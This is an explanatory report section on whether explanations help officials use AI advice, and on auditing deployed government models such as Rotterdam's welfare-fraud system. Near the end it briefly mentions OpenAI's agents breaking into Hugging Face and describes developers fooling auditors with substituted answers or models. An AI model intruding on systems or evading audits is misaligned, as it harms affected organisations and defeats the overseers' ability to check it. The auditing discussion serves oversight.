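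## Testing whether officials decide better with explanations

Faithful explanations may not help officials make better decisions. Busy officials may not read them, or may side with the model regardless. To find out whether explanations help, someone has to give people cases with known answers and compare how many they get right with and without explanations. Researchers have done this many times, but rarely with officials or on government cases.

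### What to count

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The accidents were caused partly by faults in the missiles' automatic tracking and identification systems, and partly by an established practice of leaving the missiles on automatic settings. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of ignoring advice that deserves to be followed.

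Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior view and ignoring it otherwise. It is harder to notice because an official who does this overrules the model regularly and so looks like a careful reviewer.

The overall share of correct decisions can hide all of these errors. Suppose that a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and that officials decide as follows:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
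|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the 900 cases where the model is right | 864 (96%) | 882 (98%) |
| Correct decisions in the 100 cases where the model is wrong | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |
| Correct decisions in total | 904 | 907 |

The officials make three more correct decisions in total but catch 15 fewer of the model's errors. In an experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, the explanation would have lowered overall accuracy from 68 to 61.5 percent. A study therefore has to report correct decisions separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

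### Immigration cases with wrong advice

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, came closest to a government setting. Their participants decided 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands, based on the rules of the Dutch immigration service. In one condition they had only the file and the legislation. In another, a machine-learning model also suggested a decision and estimated how certain it was. In the last, the suggestion came from written rules, which participants could look up. Half of all suggestions were wrong. The average numbers of correct decisions out of 30 were:

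| Support | Inexperienced | Experienced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Machine-learning suggestion | 23.1 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| Suggestion from written rules | 24.3 | 27.3 | 25.8 |

The written rules led to about one more correct decision in 30 than the machine-learning model, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Janssen and colleagues conclude that people found more mistakes when they could see the reasoning. They may be right, but the averages combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how many mistakes people caught. Somebody with 25.8 correct decisions must have overruled at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong suggestions, but could have overruled all 15 and also rejected a few right ones. The rules and the machine-learning model were also different systems, so the difference may not be due to the rules being readable.

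Surprisingly, the advice helped even though its suggestions were right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Perhaps the suggestions prompted people to reread the file, or the rules and certainty estimates helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The paper also credits the combination of explanation and experience, but the evidence for this is weak. Experience added 4.0 correct decisions without any algorithm and about 3.0 with either kind of algorithm, and the combined effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.87). Nearly all the participants were master's students, and the "experienced" ones knew the procedure only as applicants, having themselves applied for permission to live in the Netherlands.

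### When a readable model hides a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of readability much better. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats. Everyone saw the same flats, and everyone helped by a model saw the same predicted prices. Some of them also saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Others saw only the predictions. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

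People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the two extra ones at $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected its price less than people who could not (p = 0.003), and a repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, and those who saw a formula made the worst.

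Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself. Their third and fourth experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and again the formula did no detectable harm. Both steps would be easy for a benefits office to copy.

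The participants were members of the public working with one kind of model, so the result may not apply to caseworkers using a rule list. It does show that people who can predict a model's output, the ability Bell and colleagues measured, may still miss its mistakes.

### Following advice that fits

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. They did not find that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert in either the first study, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively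 stereotyped minority, and this was equally true of the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Civil servants may be more careful than the public, or the scandal may have made them temporarily more careful. The results fit either explanation, so an office would be rash to assume that its own staff are immune to these biases.

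Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers are right to prefer their own judgement if it is usually better than the system's. But advice that they follow only when they already agree cannot improve their decisions, and it may make them more confident in the bad ones.

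### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn instead studied who relies on AI advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, and did this ten times. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then made a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answers.

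Participants switched in 23 percent of these rounds. A random suggestion disagrees with the first answer about half the time, so they may have switched in nearly half of the disagreements. For AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. If they are right, a one-hour course on AI could make officials more dependent on it. However, they compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone.

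Switching was also not necessarily a mistake. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of 5 aircraft in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it was sensible for them to defer to a system described as extensively tested. The researchers argue that the public is a fair stand-in because junior personnel do this work, but junior personnel would hopefully score higher. The experiment did not include explanations, so it offers no evidence on whether they would have helped.

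### The pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two alone, people with AI did worse when deciding between fixed options (g = −0.27) and better when creating something, such as a text (g = 0.19), though that gain could be chance.

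Whether the experiment included explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying them. That goes a little far, because explanations that help in some settings and hurt in others could cancel out in the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues concede that they had too few studies to detect such a pattern.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) draws on 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had advice with explanations did better than people who had no support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone (7,706 participants). A vendor who reports only the first comparison can truthfully claim that explainable AI improves decisions, even though most of the improvement may come from the advice.

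Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) did not significantly affect performance.

### Why the results differ

Much depends on whether people are good at the task. When people alone were better than the AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

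| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who know a subject also know when to overrule the model. If they are right, letting staff overrule the model would help most in an office with experienced caseworkers and a mediocre model, and least in an office that bought the model because its staff were struggling.

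Explanations can also have opposing effects on how people handle wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price classification task with AI advice, and showed some of them which features had led to each suggestion. They counted how often people dropped a correct first answer for a wrong suggestion. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But perceived transparency was also associated with greater trust in the system's competence and a feeling that the system was responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. There was no comparable pattern for adopting correct suggestions. The experiment varied only the explanations, so the causal role of trust and responsibility is less certain. Still, an official who feels that the system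 shares the blame has less reason to check its advice.

Language models make this problem worse because their explanations read like arguments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, 80 people checked factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanation were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than search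 results did.

The sources helped because people could check them, and whether an explanation can be checked may be the most useful distinction for a benefits office. Suppose the explanation for the invented applicant cites a late income report. An official can look up the date in the file, and if the report arrived on time, she has caught an error. A bar chart that gives lateness a weight of 0.25 does not show her where to look. Neither explanation would reveal that the applicant was in hospital when the report was due, because the model has no feature for hospital stays. Explanations that an official can check should therefore help most with wrong data, less with bad reasoning and hardly at all with missing facts.

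Checking a suggestion takes time. Janssen and colleagues' participants spent between 40 seconds and two and a half minutes on each case, which is enough to compare a suggestion with a short file. The aircraft task allowed at most ten seconds for the first answer, so an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read would be no use there. Critics of AI-assisted targeting complained of a similar lack of time at the congressional hearing described earlier.

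### What explanations do for the people affected

Explanations may matter to claimants even if they do nothing for officials. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen compared making an algorithm accessible to outsiders with explaining its decision. The scenarios were a refused visa, where the official has little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has more. Explaining the decision affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. But the results were not consistent across the two scenarios, so an immigration service and a welfare office may not see the same benefit.

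Lakkaraju and Bastani showed with law students that a misleading explanation can also produce trust. This makes trust a doubtful goal, since a claimant is better off distrusting a wrong decision.

People who depend on benefits may also be harder to reassure than officials expect. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision (for example, eight weeks) and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others to choose the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

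The surveys did not test explanations, but they suggest that an office should not rely on its own staff to try out its letters. It should ask recipients, and measure what they can do with a letter as well as how they feel about it. The office could give volunteers an invented file and a refusal letter, and base half of the letters on a fact that the file contradicts. It would then count how many people contest the wrong refusals and how many contest the right ones, because a good letter should help people tell the two apart.

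### A trial an agency could run

An agency can test its own explanations on closed cases, so that no claimant suffers from the mistakes. Two senior officials first agree on the correct decision in each case from the full file, without seeing the model's score. The agency then assigns caseworkers at random to one of three arms:

1. **No advice.** The caseworker sees only the file.
2. **Advice alone.** She also sees the model's score and whether it flags the case.
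3. **Advice with explanation.** She also sees the explanation that the agency intends to use.

Suppose each caseworker decides 40 cases, and the model's advice is wrong in 10. If the model has not made enough real mistakes, the agency can plant some. It might record an on-time report as late, or remove a letter showing that an overpayment was the office's fault. The software should produce the explanation from the altered record, as it would in daily work, because an explanation written by hand could make the error easier or harder to spot. The agency should plant some errors that the explanation could reveal and some that it could not.

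The agency should mix the right and wrong advice in random order and give no feedback until the end, since people trust a model less after seeing it fail. It should also allow only the usual time per case, because caseworkers with more time may read explanations they would normally skip.

The results might look like this:

| | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
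| Correct where the model is right | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| Correct where the model is wrong | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The arm without advice shows how accurate the caseworkers are on their own. Here the wrong advice lowers their accuracy from 70 to 40 percent, and that drop is a direct measure of automation bias. The explanation recovers half of the loss.

A quarter of the advice in the trial is wrong, which is probably more than in practice, so the agency has to reweight the results. If the model is wrong in 10 percent of cases in practice, the overall accuracy is 79 percent without advice, 90.4 percent with advice and 91.9 percent with explanations. The explanations therefore prevent 15 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. If reading them takes one minute per case, preventing each mistake takes about 67 minutes of staff time, which seems worthwhile when the mistake would put an innocent person under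 investigation.

The number of caseworkers matters more than the number of cases. If decisions by the same caseworker are slightly correlated (0.1), a trial with 30 caseworkers in each arm would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in the cases with wrong advice. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 73 caseworkers in each arm. A small office could pool its trial with others that use the same model. An inconclusive result would not prove that explanations make no difference.

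To test for selective adherence, the agency can prepare two versions of some files that differ only in the applicant's name and nationality, and show each caseworker one version of each file at random. If caseworkers accept the same flag more often for one group, they are using the advice selectively. Comparing the second and third arms shows whether the explanation narrows that gap or helps caseworkers justify what they already believed.

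An agency with enough staff could add a fourth arm in which caseworkers record their own decision before they see the advice, as in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment. The agency can also use the same data to check whether a second reader would help. Janssen and colleagues recommend a second reader because none of their participants found every mistake. If each caseworker independently catches 40 percent of the model's errors, two would catch 64 percent. They will probably catch fewer because both see the same persuasive advice, and the agency can check this by pairing the results of caseworkers who decided the same files.

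## Auditing a system in use

Eventually someone will dispute a decision that a model helped make, and an auditor will have to find out what happened, often months later. The auditor can do this only if the office kept what is needed to rerun the case.

### What to keep

A complete record for the invented applicant would contain six items:

| Item | Her record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
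| Model version | The formula in force that day | The office may have changed it since |
| Inputs | A = B = C = 1, as the model received them | Somebody may have corrected the database |
| Threshold | 0.5 | The score alone does not show why the office flagged her |
| Output | 0.8, flagged | A rerun has to match it |
| Explanation | The letter, with the method and reference case | Another reference case would give other reasons |
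| Official's action | What she saw, what she decided and why | The decision may not have followed the flag |

Suppose the office later learns that the income report arrived on time, and corrects its database. An auditor who runs the case on the corrected data gets 0.3 and no flag. She needs the old inputs to tell whether somebody changed the formula or the model worked correctly on wrong data. When she runs the model on those inputs, she gets 0.8 again and knows that the fault was in the data. If the office ranks people, as Rotterdam did, it also has to keep everyone else's scores, because they determined the cut-off.

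In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and data behind it. An office that holds the model file can meet most of this requirement by storing a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An office that uses a vendor's model over the internet may have only a version name, and the vendor may update or retire the model before anyone investigates.

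### When the answers vary between runs

The invented formula gives 0.8 every time, but a language model may answer the same request differently because it usually picks its words partly at random. The office can set the model's "temperature" to 0, which makes it always choose the most probable next word, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 words or parts of words. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

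The cause is that computers round as they add, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects that order. An asylum summary could therefore differ depending on how busy the server was. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Fixing the order slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later software reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56 percent drop in output when just one request in a group needed a repeatable answer, and proposes a method that slows only the requests that need it. These slowdowns matter to a company with millions of users, but an office that decides a few hundred cases a day could easily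 tolerate them.

It can do so only if it controls the server. OpenAI lets customers fix the random choices and track changes to its system, but has warned that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested thousands of answers and found occasional differences.

The model's input can change as well. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a system may add retrieved documents, stored memories and database results to the user's request. The office should therefore keep the full text the model received, and replay the recorded database results instead of querying the live database.

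If an exact rerun is impossible, the auditor can run the case 20 times. If the model recommends refusal every time, she can be 95 percent confident that its chance of doing so is at least 86 percent. If it recommends refusal 11 times, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss. An exactly repeatable system would give the same refusal every time, even if approval had been almost as probable, so the auditor should follow any exact rerun with several runs that allow random choices.

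### What each level of access allows

A rerun shows that the record is complete. Whether the explanation is faithful is a further question, and the tests described earlier need different kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | Tests of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Read about the purpose, data sources and human steps | None |
| Outputs only | Read past inputs, scores, explanations and decisions | A search for contradictions, such as identical files with different reasons |
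| Right to query | Submit cases of her own | Removing or keeping named features, infidelity, counterfactuals, planted hints, swapped nationalities, predicting the next decision |
| Full access | Use the code, weights and training data | All of these, plus randomising the weights, retraining (including ROAR) and examining activations |

The auditor's right to query must cover both the model that produces the scores and the software that writes the explanations. To cut text from a language model's reasoning, the auditor also needs a service that lets her supply part of that reasoning.

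"Full access" combines "white-box" access to a model's internals with "outside-the-box" access to its code, training data and documentation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two, and an auditor may get one without the other. An auditor with only the weights can randomise them, but she can't retrain the model without the data.

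### Is the right to query enough?

Casper and colleagues think queries alone are not enough for an audit. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but a finite number of them generally cannot prove that it doesn't, because there are too many possible combinations of inputs. The difficulty depends heavily on how many inputs the model has. Eight queries reveal everything about the invented formula. Twenty yes-or-no inputs would take about a million queries, which a computer can still manage, but no computer could try every combination of Rotterdam's 315 inputs.

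They add that an auditor who can only query a system cannot examine its parts separately, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries, arguing that they are the minimum for an informative audit, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The last point holds only if the auditor queries the same system that the office uses.

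In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power to measure what deeper access adds. One task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough computing power to use them. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs, which queries provide.

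In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer for a different, similar input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at telling real answers from false ones. An auditor with access to the score and all the internal layers would rank a false answer as more suspicious than a real one about 69 percent of the time on average, which is still far from reliable.

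The models in these two tasks had only five inputs, and Goyal and colleagues note that better auditing methods might do more with the same access. A benefits office with good records should also do better than the coin-toss result. Its auditor can mix real past cases with altered ones and compare the model's answers on the real cases with the logged scores. A vendor that had substituted a cleaner model would then have to recognise every past case to avoid being caught. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently should therefore ask for more queries first, while one who doubts the vendor's honesty needs the model file.

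### Giving access without giving away secrets

Most of the good reasons to limit access are arguments against publication, and an audit can stay confidential, as the EU's Court of Justice recognised in its ruling on trade secrets. Training data describe real people, a competitor could copy a vendor's model, and publishing the features would help smugglers more than travellers. Classified systems raise a separate problem, because few auditors have clearance to see them.

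Casper and colleagues describe several ways to arrange an audit. The agency can give auditors a mock model and invented data to write their tests with, then run those tests on the real system. Auditors who need the model's weights can work in a secure room on the premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can require auditors to keep information confidential, and the law can require them to be independent, as it does for financial auditors in the United States.

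If the agency runs the tests itself, the auditor has to trust that it used the real model. She can rely less on trust by watching the run, checking the hash of the model file, and including some test cases whose logged scores she already has.

Confidential access can also be too narrow to achieve much. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at the company's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An agency should settle the terms of access in its contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

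### The Rotterdam audit

The journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had much better access than most official auditors, though it took them nearly two years to get it. Lighthouse Reports sent information requests to governments across Europe and contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam provided its model. The city first released the source code, a list of the model's features and their importance, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It later released the file for the model, which the consultancy Accenture had helped to develop.

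Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each feature instead. But the web page with the charts also contained the rows of data, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists instead restricted access to it, used it for the audit, and planned to delete it after publication. Because the most useful part of the audit depended on a privacy breach, it is a poor model for other auditors.

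The model was a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees. The journalists tested all 315 inputs in two ways. They compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents, and they changed one fact for everyone, as in the earlier gender experiment. They counted a person as flagged if her score would have placed her in the top 10 percent of the training data.

The two comparisons often gave different results. Parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7, but recording everyone as a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that tend to accompany parenthood. For gender, other facts partly offset the effect. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02.

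Some facts can't be changed alone. For example, a record can't list a person as childless and also as having two children. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies in the code and data and changed the linked facts together. They also repeated the tests on artificial data, mostly with similar results.

Their main findings were as follows:

- Age mattered most by the city's own measure, and younger people scored higher. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.
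- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.
- Changing gender alone made women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men.
- A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model had therefore learned its most important feature from very few young people. The code also contained a check for whether groups such as women were over-represented among high scores. Querying the model could not have revealed this check, which the city confirmed it had not used.

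In the city's evaluations, the model performed 50 percent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50 percent refers to the share of investigations that found a violation. Investigators found violations in about 21 percent of a random sample, so they would have found them in about 32 percent of the cases the model selected, though about two-thirds of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong.

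The journalists could not establish whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. They lacked the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not tell whether young people really broke the rules more often or how many innocent women the model had flagged. They also lacked the real threshold for flagging someone. If everyone were a migrant mother, the model would flag 26 percent of people at the threshold from the training data and nearly half at the journalists' estimate of the real one. Some of their hypothetical people may also have been unrealistic, and the results apply only to the version that the city used in 2020 and 2021.

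Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam counted wrong flags by group as part of its audit. Rotterdam could have produced these counts by age, gender and language without releasing personal data, by running a short program from the journalists.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the choice of features four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

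### Registers and logs in 2026

An auditor first has to know that a system exists. The Netherlands lists such systems in its public Algorithm Register (2026), which had 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. Forty-one of the June entries were categorized as high-risk AI systems. Amsterdam had published 69 entries and Rotterdam 28, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register but published nothing.

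The entry for Amsterdam's Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives the model's purpose, its data sources, the steps employees took and the impact assessments the city carried out. It groups the inputs under headings such as "information about assets" and does not give the weights, the threshold or the code. The start date field is empty. A reader can learn from the entry whom to ask for more information but cannot use it to test the model.

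Nobody knows how complete the register is, because there is no full list to compare it with. The best evidence comes from October 2024, when the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433, of which only 5 percent were in the register, according to DataGuidance. Coverage has probably improved since then, and not every system has to be registered. But the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) still rated progress on registration as insufficient in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), and blamed the near-absence of any duty to register. According to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026), the authority also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms, so the figure of 41 may be too low.

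The government decided against a legal duty for the time being. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) says that the state secretary preferred common standards that auditors could check, and that he had asked the government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will not replace the register. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* explains that the database focuses on the products providers supply, while the register shows what public bodies use, including algorithms that are not AI.

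Registers describe systems, so an auditor also needs logs of individual cases. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to trace how the systems functioned, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs. Both duties follow the delayed timetable for high-risk systems described earlier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the Act does not define any way to prove which version of a model produced an output.

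The Act as adopted sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless other law provides otherwise. If a claimant appeals after a year, the office might already have lawfully deleted the evidence. Keeping logs forever would create a privacy problem, since they contain people's debts and addresses. A sensible office would keep each record until nobody can challenge the decision, then delete it.
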